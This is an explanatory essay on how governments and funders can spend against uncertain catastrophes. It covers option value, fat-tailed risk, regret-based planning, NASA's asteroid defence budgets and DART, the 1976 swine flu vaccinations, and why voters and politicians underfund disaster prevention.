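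Suppose a resort in a wild valley would be worth $100 million. Preserving the valley will turn out to be worth either $180 million or nothing, with equal odds, and the government will know which in ten years. Preservation is worth $90 million on average, which is less than the resort. But if the government waits, it can keep the valley if it proves valuable and otherwise build a late resort worth, say, $80 million. Waiting is therefore worth $130 million on average. A government that ignored its chance to learn would undervalue preserving the valley for now by $40 million, which is called the option value.

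In the valley, irreversibility is a reason for restraint, but spending can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of fishing boats, which are hard to convert to another use. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes a dilemma in which the build-up of greenhouse gases may prove hugely expensive and irreversible, but huge investments in carbon-free technology may prove partly unnecessary and just as hard to recover. Learning over time poses a similar difficulty, because climate change is slow enough to allow corrections along the way, but the climate keeps responding to past emissions for centuries.

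A funder should compare how hard it would be to reverse an unnecessary precaution with how hard it would be to reverse the harm caused by waiting. CFCs were a fairly clear case. A government that banned spray cans in 1975 and then learned that the chemistry was wrong could have lifted the ban within months. If it had waited and the chemistry was right, nobody could have taken back the CFCs released in the meantime, which stay in the atmosphere for decades or longer. The value of keeping options open therefore favoured early cuts, but it would have favoured waiting if the only available measure had been to rebuild an entire industry at great expense.

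Waiting is also useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Often it arrives only because someone acts. Postponing a new type of vaccine plant, for example, doesn't show how quickly it can produce doses, so a small early project may be worth more than its direct benefits. In *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), Hanemann adds that some of the results need changing when the choice is how much to develop, rather than all or nothing. Officials who want to wait to keep their options open should be able to say what they expect to learn and by when.

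### Losses without an obvious limit

The cost-loss rule works with averages, which suits a funder who faces many moderate risks, because gains and losses even out over time. It is less suitable when a single loss could ruin everyone, and an official may be tempted to ignore such a loss because it is unlikely. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the UN's climate panel calls outcomes with a probability of 0–5% "extremely unlikely". Most risks that people insure against, such as a car crash or an early death in a given year, fall in that range. He estimates that at least half of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes this unlikely.

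Weitzman went further and argued that the worst outcomes could overwhelm the rest of the calculation. His argument has four steps:

1. Past experience reveals a lot about ordinary outcomes and very little about extreme ones, so nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes spread.
2. An honest forecast has to allow for this by averaging over many possible spreads. This gives it a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of ever larger disasters falls only slowly.
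3. As people become poorer, each remaining unit of consumption matters more to them. In the formula that economists commonly use, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
4. In the tail, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of having one more unit in the future is therefore infinite.

Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. To get a usable number, he set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If that value is 1,000 times annual consumption and the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With a value of 100 times annual consumption, his rough estimate for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows the right value for a civilisation, so the answer depends heavily on a guess.

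He estimated about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and about a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, based on 22 published studies and an allowance for gases that warming itself would release. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He did not recommend spending everything on climate change, and said he did not know how much more caution his theorem justified. His main practical advice was to find out how likely the extreme outcomes are and to research emergency measures that could quickly make them less likely.

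Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted that extreme outcomes matter but thought the theorem rested on special assumptions. One is that a total loss of consumption is infinitely bad. If that were so, he argued, we would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid, however tiny the probability of an impact. But societies tolerate tiny risks of total loss when preventing them is ruinously expensive. If the loss is finite, so is the result, though it can still be very large.

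Nordhaus also thought that Weitzman had exaggerated the chance of extreme warming by averaging the upper limits of separate studies. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits gives the weak study too much influence. Combining the data gives a much narrower range. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, Nordhaus derived an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is still alarming but rules out arbitrarily high warming.

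Finally, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how fat the tail had been. With a tail about as fat as the data suggested, the theorem would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which he thought higher than people normally show. Risk aversion here measures how steeply the value of extra consumption rises as people become poorer. This part of his reply is less convincing. Martin and Pindyck report that economists use values from 2 to 5 or even higher. Nordhaus's own estimate from the worst declines, which relies partly on Liberia alone, would lower the requirement to about 3.4. No national disaster since 1950 resembles the collapse of the whole world economy.

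His most useful point for a funder is that the theorem does not include the effect of any policy. The harm an unstoppable asteroid would do is no reason to spend money on deflecting it. The case for spending depends on how much of the risk a given sum would remove. He illustrates a practical test with building codes. A city could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000, and see whether the best distance between houses and the fault keeps changing. If the distance settles down, the city can leave out the most extreme cases. If it keeps growing, the analysis cannot supply a best answer, and somebody has to decide openly where to stop.

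Weitzman and Nordhaus never agreed on the theorem, but their advice differs less than their theories. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered it implausible that unlikely disasters would have little influence on the analysis. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. A funder can reasonably refuse both to treat a small probability as zero and to grant a request for unlimited money based only on how bad the outcome would be.

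### Several catastrophes at once

Assessing catastrophes one at a time can be a mistake, even when each has a finite cost and a known probability. Martin and Pindyck show this with two future catastrophes, each of which would halve consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its present and future consumption. If only one of them existed, people would give up at most 33% to avert it, less than the required 35%. The threat of the second raises this limit to 40%, because people expect to be poorer and to need what is left more.

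Each project would be worthwhile on its own, since it is worth 40% and costs 35%. But people would pay only 60% to avert both, not 80%. Once they have given up 40% to avert one, averting the other is worth only a third of what remains, which is less than the 35% it costs. Averting just one is therefore best, though averting both is still better than averting neither.

In the general version, the benefits of averting catastrophes add up while the costs multiply, once both are measured in human welfare. Each project leaves people poorer, so paying for the next one reduces their welfare more. Starting with the project that looks best and working down the list can lead to the wrong choice. Two smaller projects can be better than one large one, so the only reliable method is to compare every combination.

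Martin and Pindyck tried this on seven threats, using rough figures that they describe as speculative and largely illustrative. Costs and benefits are percentages of consumption, given up permanently:

| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it | Most people would pay, risk aversion 2 | Avert it? | Most people would pay, risk aversion 4 | Avert it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major viral pandemic | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
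| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but funding all of them is not the best choice in either case. The best set includes pandemic prevention in both cases, but whether it includes climate depends on how much people dislike severe losses. The table is therefore more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for choosing projects.

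A foundation with a few million dollars can ignore this problem, since its grants do not change how rich society is. A finance ministry cannot always ignore it, because many small projects can together have the same effect as a few large ones. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, each project costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, but society should stop after 17 of them. A ministry that assessed proposals one by one would have no reason to stop there.

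### When nobody can give a probability

All these methods need a probability, or at least a rough distribution. For a new technology or an unfamiliar virus, experts may refuse to give one, or give figures so far apart that an average means little.

The best-known response is the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This stops officials from demanding proof before they act, as British officials in effect did over BSE. But it gives no guidance on how much to spend, and officials can't calculate whether a measure is cost-effective without knowing the probability of the damage. Stronger versions require whoever wants to introduce a product or activity to show that it is safe.

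The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Blocking nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and patients may die waiting for a new drug that has been delayed. In his view, the principle's advice seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Weitzman raised a similar worry about his own theorem. He asked whether applying it too literally would stop all progress, and how the worst outcomes of climate change compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

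The swine flu vaccinations of 1976 show that the objection is sometimes valid. But it does not rule out every precaution, since only six of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases involved a precaution with a risk of its own. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle. When the probabilities are unknown and the worst outcomes are catastrophic, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, as long as the precaution is not too costly and does not create comparable dangers. A funder who relies on this principle should therefore list the harms of the precaution beside those of the hazard.

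Robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts from the available plans. Analysts use computers to test each plan against many possible futures, often thousands, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plans and look for one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. They often compare plans by regret, the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have cost.

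The measure that averts $300 million is simple enough to do by hand. Waiting for the study again cuts the averted loss to $100 million, and all figures are in millions of dollars:

| Plan | Total cost if the hazard is not real | Total cost if it is real | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 300 | 250 |
| Take the whole measure now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait for the study, then act late | 5 | 255 | 205 |
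| Start the slowest part during the study | 15 | 55 | 15 |

Starting the slowest part has by far the smallest possible regret, and working this out doesn't require a probability. It is also the cheapest of the four plans on average at any probability between about 6% and 88%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 80% can therefore both support it without resolving their disagreement.

The result depends on which plans and futures the analysts included. If the early start cost $30 million of the $50 million, the range in which it is cheapest would shrink to between 13% and 75%. If the precaution could itself cause a disaster, the table would need another column. Adding a more extreme future can also change which plan has the smallest regret, even if nobody finds that future plausible, so someone still has to judge which futures to include. If one expert puts the chance at 1% and another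 at 50%, their disagreement is too wide for any plan in the table to be best for both, and the funder has to decide whether the chance is above 6%.

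## Choosing what to pay for first

In the last example, the best plan at most probabilities was to start the slowest part of a measure while a study was still running. Funders usually have more to choose from than one measure and one study. What they can buy against a future threat falls into six broad kinds:

| Purchase | When it should come first | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Nobody knows how large the threat is or whether it is growing | A telescope survey for asteroids |
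| Research that settles the question | Experts disagree about something an experiment could show | Crashing a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid |
| Measures useful under any outcome | The measure is worth its cost even if the threat never arrives | Better hospital ventilation, which also reduces ordinary infections |
| Capacity with a long lead time | Building it takes longer than the final warning is likely to allow | A vaccine factory |
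| Stockpiles | Demand will outrun production once the harm begins, and the goods keep | Antiviral drugs |
| Full prevention | The threat is well established, or any later action would come too late | Ending the production of CFCs |

Monitoring usually comes first, because it is fairly cheap and every later decision relies on it. Research comes next if its results would change the plan. Measures that would be useful whatever happens can start at once, since nobody has to agree first on how likely the risk is. But people who want money for ordinary projects have an incentive to describe them this way, so a funder should ask how much the project would reduce the particular harm in the warning.

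A factory can make a vaccine against a new strain once it appears, but the first doses take months. A stockpile is available on the first day, but it may not suit the strain that arrives, and it expires. The United States paid for both when fear of bird flu led it to spend heavily on influenza from 2005.

Full prevention tends to come last because it costs the most. It can come earlier if it is cheap and easy to reverse, as the bans on CFC spray cans were.

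A funder staging its spending should first buy whatever is cheap, slow to build or informative, and then attach a date and a test to each larger step. The date is the last day the step can start and still finish in time. Without it, the funder can go on studying the hazard until it is too late to do anything else. The test is an observation that would justify going ahead, and it guards against taking a step simply because people have prepared for it.

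Staging also takes time. If the harm could begin before the first results arrive, a funder has to pay for several steps at once and accept that some of the money will go to waste.

### Planetary defence

Asteroids suit this approach because searching for them can resolve most of the uncertainty about the risk. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid long enough to know its orbit, they can usually tell whether it could hit the Earth in the next century, and almost all turn out to be harmless.

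In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, on about $4 million a year. Asteroids of that size could cause a global disaster, and they are fewer and easier to see than smaller ones. NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed the target, about three years late.

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, points out that Congress provided no money for the new search. For five years NASA kept spending less than $4 million a year on it, which was below the travel budget of its headquarters staff. Dreier's figures for the following decade, in millions of dollars, are these:

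| Fiscal year | White House request | Amount received | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | The White House planned to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA proposed moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | |
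| 2016 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Congress added money for a deflection test |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | Congress added more |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA formally proposed the test |

The danger from asteroids was the same throughout, so something else must explain the increases. A National Research Council report in 2010 had shown what larger budgets would buy, but NASA also argued in its requests for 2011 and 2014 that astronauts would need asteroids to visit. In February 2013 an 18-metre meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, but it had little to do with the increases because the White House had already settled on the request that doubled the budget. Dreier suspects that Congress took up the deflection test because a laboratory in Maryland had run out of planetary missions to manage. He infers this from the timing, and he works for the Planetary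 Society, which campaigns for space spending. The link to human spaceflight is better supported, because NASA stated it in its budget requests.

The search missed its deadline. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), astronomers had found about 24% of the 140-metre asteroids by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025. At that pace, they would reach 90% in the late 2040s. Smaller objects still arrive with almost no notice. In July 2019, astronomers discovered an asteroid 60 to 130 metres across on the day it passed the Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit.

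#### Testing a deflection

Finding a dangerous asteroid is of limited use if nobody can move it. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was a fairly cheap way to find out whether crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid could move it. Dreier's figures for DART's cost, some of them projections, add up to about $314 million.

NASA picked Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Neither threatens the Earth. The pair dims slightly whenever one passes into the other's shadow, so astronomers could time the orbit from the ground and detect even a small change. To count as a success, the change had to be at least 73 seconds, according to SpaceNews.

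The spacecraft hit Dimorphos on 26 September 2022. Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023) found in *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* that the orbit had shortened by 33 minutes, give or take one minute, from about 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 22 minutes. If Dimorphos had merely absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about 7 minutes. The rest came from recoil as the impact threw rock back the way the spacecraft had come. Simulations before the impact had given a very wide range of possible changes, extending to more than 40 minutes, and the test narrowed that range to a measured value.

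Engineers cannot predict from one asteroid how others would respond to an impact, because the recoil depends on what they are made of. A European spacecraft, Hera, has gone to inspect the damage to Dimorphos, the asteroid that DART hit. The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* describes pictures, released on 25 November 2026, of a crater covering nearly all of the side that was struck. Dimorphos is now tumbling chaotically. Hera's mission scientist, Michael Kueppers, said that engineers need this investigation before they can use the method on an asteroid heading for Earth.

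#### The next telescope

Telescopes on the ground are poor at detecting dark asteroids and those approaching from the direction of the Sun. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, should find both. Its goal is to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 metres within five years and 90% in about 12.

The telescope began as a 2016 proposal, and NASA repeatedly gave it less money than it needed. For 2023 the project expected to need $174.2 million and received $90 million. Partly as a result, its estimated lifetime cost rose from under $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the latest launch date slipped from 2026 to June 2028. The NASA Office of Inspector General recommended stable funding for the rest of the project.

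Congress has since been more generous. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that it provided $300 million for the telescope in 2026, when the White House had asked for $266.3 million. For 2027, a House committee has proposed at least $283.7 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Teams were assembling and testing the spacecraft in May 2026, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. JPL's *NEO Surveyor's Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) reports that the sunshade arrived in May 2026, ahead of schedule. If the launch and survey go to plan, NASA will reach the target set in 2005 around 2040, about twenty years late.

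#### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The investment in monitoring was publicly tested in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had spotted 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, on 27 December 2024, and the first estimates of its orbit showed that it could hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's rules require it to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies if an asteroid more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.

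The asteroid also met the conditions for an international response, which the European Space Agency (ESA) lists as a size above 50 metres and a chance of impact above 1% within the next 50 years. Meeting them activated two groups endorsed by the United Nations, one that coordinates observations and one that advises on space missions.

The first formal notice, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance of impact at 1.3%. SpaceDaily reported the rise to 3.1%, Sky at Night Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4* followed the daily fall, and the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) closed the matter:

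| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact |
| --- | --- |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The estimate rose because better observations had narrowed down where the asteroid could be, not because anyone had made a mistake. As a simplification, suppose that on the possible impact date the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, and that the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on that line. The chance of impact is then 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If another observation then shortens the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. Most asteroids that are first noticed as a small risk and are going to miss follow this pattern. Officials who know this can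 treat a rise from 1% to 3% as a reason to pay for more telescope time, as they did in this case.

The Space Review quotes Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, as saying, "Everything that we've been preparing started happening." *Lessons Learned 2024 YR4* (2025) credits decades of work on telescopes and the institutions that share their results. That is NASA's view of its own performance, but less than four weeks passed between the first notice and the all-clear, which supports it.

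It was also lucky that the chance of impact fell before the asteroid, which was moving away, became too faint to observe until 2028. If the chance had still been 3% when the asteroid went out of view, governments would have had to decide whether to start building a spacecraft during three years without new data, or wait and have only four years left before the possible impact.

Staging has therefore had limited success in planetary defence. NASA looked for the largest asteroids first, tested a deflection on a harmless target and used cheap observations to avoid an expensive mistake. But the 2005 step had a deadline and a test but no funding, and the budget grew for reasons largely unrelated to the plan.

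### The swine flu programme of 1976

In March 1976 the outbreak at Fort Dix was the only evidence Ford's advisers had. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers, so it could pass between people. Nobody had found it spreading anywhere else.

Only the decision to make the vaccine had a real deadline. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in hens' eggs and needed an order by early spring to deliver it by autumn. But David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended both making the vaccine and giving it to almost everyone, and Ford announced both on 24 March as a single decision.

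Officials had time to reconsider. Winter in the southern hemisphere passed without an outbreak. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine and had stood beside Ford at the announcement, began to argue for storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress passed a law making the government the defendant in any claims. Officials treated the insurers' refusal as an obstacle to overcome, and vaccinations began on 1 October.

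Officials suspended the vaccinations on 16 December, after eleven weeks, because of the reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 among the 40 million. The vaccine's benefits would have outweighed this harm in a pandemic, but no pandemic came, so the vaccine had almost no benefit.

Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they concluded that specialists had been overconfident in theories based on very little evidence. Some had also had existing agendas that a national campaign would serve, and health officials had been too eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. Nobody had questioned the scientific reasoning or the practical arrangements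 closely enough, and officials had given too little thought to the press and to their agencies' long-term credibility.

They also found that officials committed themselves in March to more than they had to decide at that stage, and didn't set out the uncertainties in a way that would have prompted them to think again. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had proposed storing the vaccine, had also wanted to know what evidence would justify using it. Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later turned this into a general test, which they called Alexander's question: what new facts, if they arrived by a certain date, would make you change your decision?

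With that question in mind, officials could have written a plan like this one in March:

| Step | Decide by | Go ahead if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order the vaccine and organise clinics | End of March | The virus has spread between people |
| Vaccinate those most likely to die of flu | 1 October | Anyone has found a second outbreak, including in the southern hemisphere |
| Vaccinate everyone else | As soon as the evidence allows | The virus is spreading widely and the first doses have caused no serious harm |

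This plan would have cost nearly as much as the real one until October. But if the virus had not come, nobody would have had the injection.

#### The case for the decision

Sencer never accepted that the decision was wrong. In 2006 he and his former colleague Donald Millar wrote that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. The cost-loss rule supports the decision to make the vaccine. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 5%, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the vaccine would avert at least $2.7 billion of harm if one occurred, or about $12 for each American.

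Their worry that stored vaccine would reach people too slowly was also better founded than critics tend to admit. At the programme's pace of less than four million people a week, vaccinating 200 million people would have taken about a year. More people would have come forward during a pandemic, and clinics might have worked faster, but a flu epidemic can peak within weeks, so stockpiled vaccine would have reached many people too late.

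This is a reason to rehearse delivery, and perhaps to offer early doses to people at high risk even without a second outbreak. It is a much weaker reason to keep vaccinating healthy young adults in November, after nine months without another outbreak.

### Signs that the portfolio is wrong

A funder can often tell that a budget is badly chosen without knowing whether the threat is real. One sign is that every item leads to a report. If the studies confirm the hazard but nobody has started on anything that takes five years to build, the funder can predict the harm more accurately but is no better equipped to prevent it. A funder can test for this by asking what would happen in the week after a study confirmed the warning. If the next step would be another study, the portfolio lacks the capacity to act.

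Some parts of a programme may also lag behind others. The NASA Office of Inspector General expects NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a large new ground-based facility, to find far more asteroids than existing telescopes do. Older telescopes will have to help track them, but staff at two observatories said overdue maintenance already limits this work, and one of the observatories needs to replace two old cameras. The 1976 programme had a similar weakness, because the government ordered vaccine before it knew who would insure the manufacturers.

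A budget that falls sharply when one project ends deserves a closer look. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows planned spending on planetary defence falling from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028. Much of that drop is harmless, since a finished telescope costs less to run than to build. But the plan includes no money for another space mission, although scientists have urged NASA to practise sending a spacecraft quickly to inspect a threatening asteroid. That would be a sensible next step after DART, but no date has been set for it.

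Failures in stockpiles are harder to notice. A $60 million store of drugs that lasts six years costs $10 million a year to maintain, plus storage. If the budget covers only the first purchase, the country is unprotected once the drugs expire after six years, even though they are still in the warehouse and the inventory. Whoever approves the purchase should therefore also approve the replacements, or choose something that lasts longer.

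## Why voters, politicians and agencies put prevention last

Politicians must approve even a well-chosen set of purchases, and agencies must carry it out, but both have reasons to prefer relief. From 1985 to 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million on preparing for them. The usual explanation, that voters reward relief and ignore preparedness, is partly right. But surveys suggest that voters like prevention more than politicians think, and some obstacles have little to do with voters.

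### What voters reward

The spending figures come from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), the best-known study of the question. Healy and Malhotra combined county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending and disaster damage. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

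Healy and Malhotra tested whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more in the three years before the election. To account for other differences between counties that affect voting, they compared each county with itself at other elections and removed nationwide swings. They also allowed for disaster damage and the county's previous result.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on vote share.

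Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for this. Short memories did not seem to matter, because relief in the final year won about as many votes as relief over three years. Confusion over which president deserved the credit did not seem to matter either, because preparedness projects that began and ended within one term also won no votes. The type of relief did matter, since direct payments to individuals won votes and collective relief such as debris removal did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so there is too little data to tell whether voters would reward preparedness that benefited them personally. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Healy and Malhotra conceded that they had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

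The main weakness of Healy and Malhotra's study is that politicians choose where relief goes. Counties that had voted for the president's party received more. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for past votes, but officials may also have sent money to places where their party was already gaining support.

#### The $15 estimate

The same study is the source of the claim that $1 of preparedness avoids about $15 of damage, which advocates like to quote in budget bids. The calculation has three steps:

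1. A county that received 1% more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles had about 0.105% less damage in the current one.
2. National damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million. One per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle.
3. A levee goes on working after the first four years, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than early ones. With 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, the total is about 2.1 times one cycle's savings, or roughly $15.

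The evidence that preparedness reduces damage is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. With the margin of error in the first step, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The second step assumes that the same percentage applies in the few places where most of the damage occurs. Counties also tend to receive preparedness money after a disaster, when damage would have fallen anyway. Healy and Malhotra corrected for this by including past damage, which lowered their estimate.

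Healy and Malhotra also point out that $15 is an average for projects the government has already chosen. If it chose the most urgent ones first, the next project will be worth less than the average. The figure is a reason to look for good projects, but a funder still has to apply the cost-loss rule to each one.

### What people say they want

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, whereas the federal government gave it about 6% in Healy and Malhotra's data.

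Bechtel and Mannino found no evidence that people who have lived through a disaster want more preparation. This held whether they measured exposure by people's own accounts or by records of damage and injuries in the county. Patience was a better predictor of support for preparation. So advocates should not count on a disaster to create lasting support. Healy and Malhotra cite polls of New Orleans residents after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, a year after the hurricane, 30% named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differ, so the real decline was probably smaller.

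Information had more effect than experience. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that, according to experts, more preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average among those who received no information. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly.

In a second experiment, people read about a local dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. Support averaged 6.3 out of 10 when the dam cost $14 million and only slightly more, 6.8, when it cost $2 million. Both experiments measured opinions immediately after people read the information, and the claim about Katrina came with no opposing argument, so the effects might be smaller in a real campaign.

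Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022), and found that people were equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically assume that voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study. When told what their state was spending, the average member of the public wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. That shows goodwill towards preparedness, but people can ask for more of everything in a survey.

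*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults. Of these, 69% would give prevention (including preparedness) priority over relief, and 20% would put relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for extra prevention and by 1.5 for extra relief.

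They also looked at real votes, and found only 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of these, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects in the same period, but one more defeat would have lowered the preparedness rate to 73%. Supporters had also put some of the measures to voters soon after a disaster.

The studies mostly measure different things:

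| Study | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healy and Malhotra | Votes in real elections, whatever people knew about the spending | Relief won votes and preparedness did not |
| Bechtel and Mannino | How people divide an imaginary budget | Nearly half went to preparedness |
| Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor | What people want and what legislators are willing to fund | People valued both equally, but legislators leaned towards relief |
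| Gilens and colleagues | Support for imaginary governors with a stated record | Prevention won more support than relief |

These results can all be true, because people may favour prevention when asked about it but never hear which politicians have funded it. The studies disagree mainly about interpretation. Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but election results alone cannot show that. Short also goes too far when he says, in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), that officials are wrong to expect no reward from voters. His respondents learned about each governor's spending from a neutral sentence. In a real campaign, many voters would hear nothing about it, and others would hear about it from an opponent who called it a waste.

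### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Voters who want prevention may still have good reason to be suspicious of officials who spend more on it. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that officials spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. The voters do this because, unlike the officials, they don't know what the officials' motives are.

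A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose that 20 out of 100 officials want to reward their donors with construction contracts, so they propose flood defences whether or not their town needs them. The other 80 are honest and propose defences only when their town needs them, which is 30% of the time. Voters cannot judge the need for themselves. Of the 44 resulting proposals, 20 come from self-serving officials, so a proposal raises the chance that its author is self-serving from 20% to 45%. For an unknown challenger, the chance is still 20%. Voters who want honest officials therefore have a reason to replace anyone who proposes flood defences.

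Voters are more suspicious of spending on flood defences than of spending on relief, because everyone can see a flood once it has happened. Honest officials expect this suspicion and stop proposing even the defences the town needs. Self-serving officials who want another term also hold back. Because both kinds of official act the same way, voters have no reason to replace anyone, even though they know the town is poorly protected.

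If this is the main problem, publicising the benefits of prevention will do little, since voters in the model already know them. They need someone independent to confirm that a particular project is necessary and that nobody is profiting from it improperly.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Gilens and colleagues found that their respondents did not regard possible corruption as a strong reason to prefer relief, but nothing in the survey gave respondents a reason to suspect a particular governor. They also point out that military spending is popular even though it is hard to monitor and prepares for uncertain threats. Healy and Malhotra found no clear electoral punishment for preparedness spending, but this does not settle the question either, because officials who expect punishment would avoid the spending in the first place.

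### How the fear of blame distorts decisions

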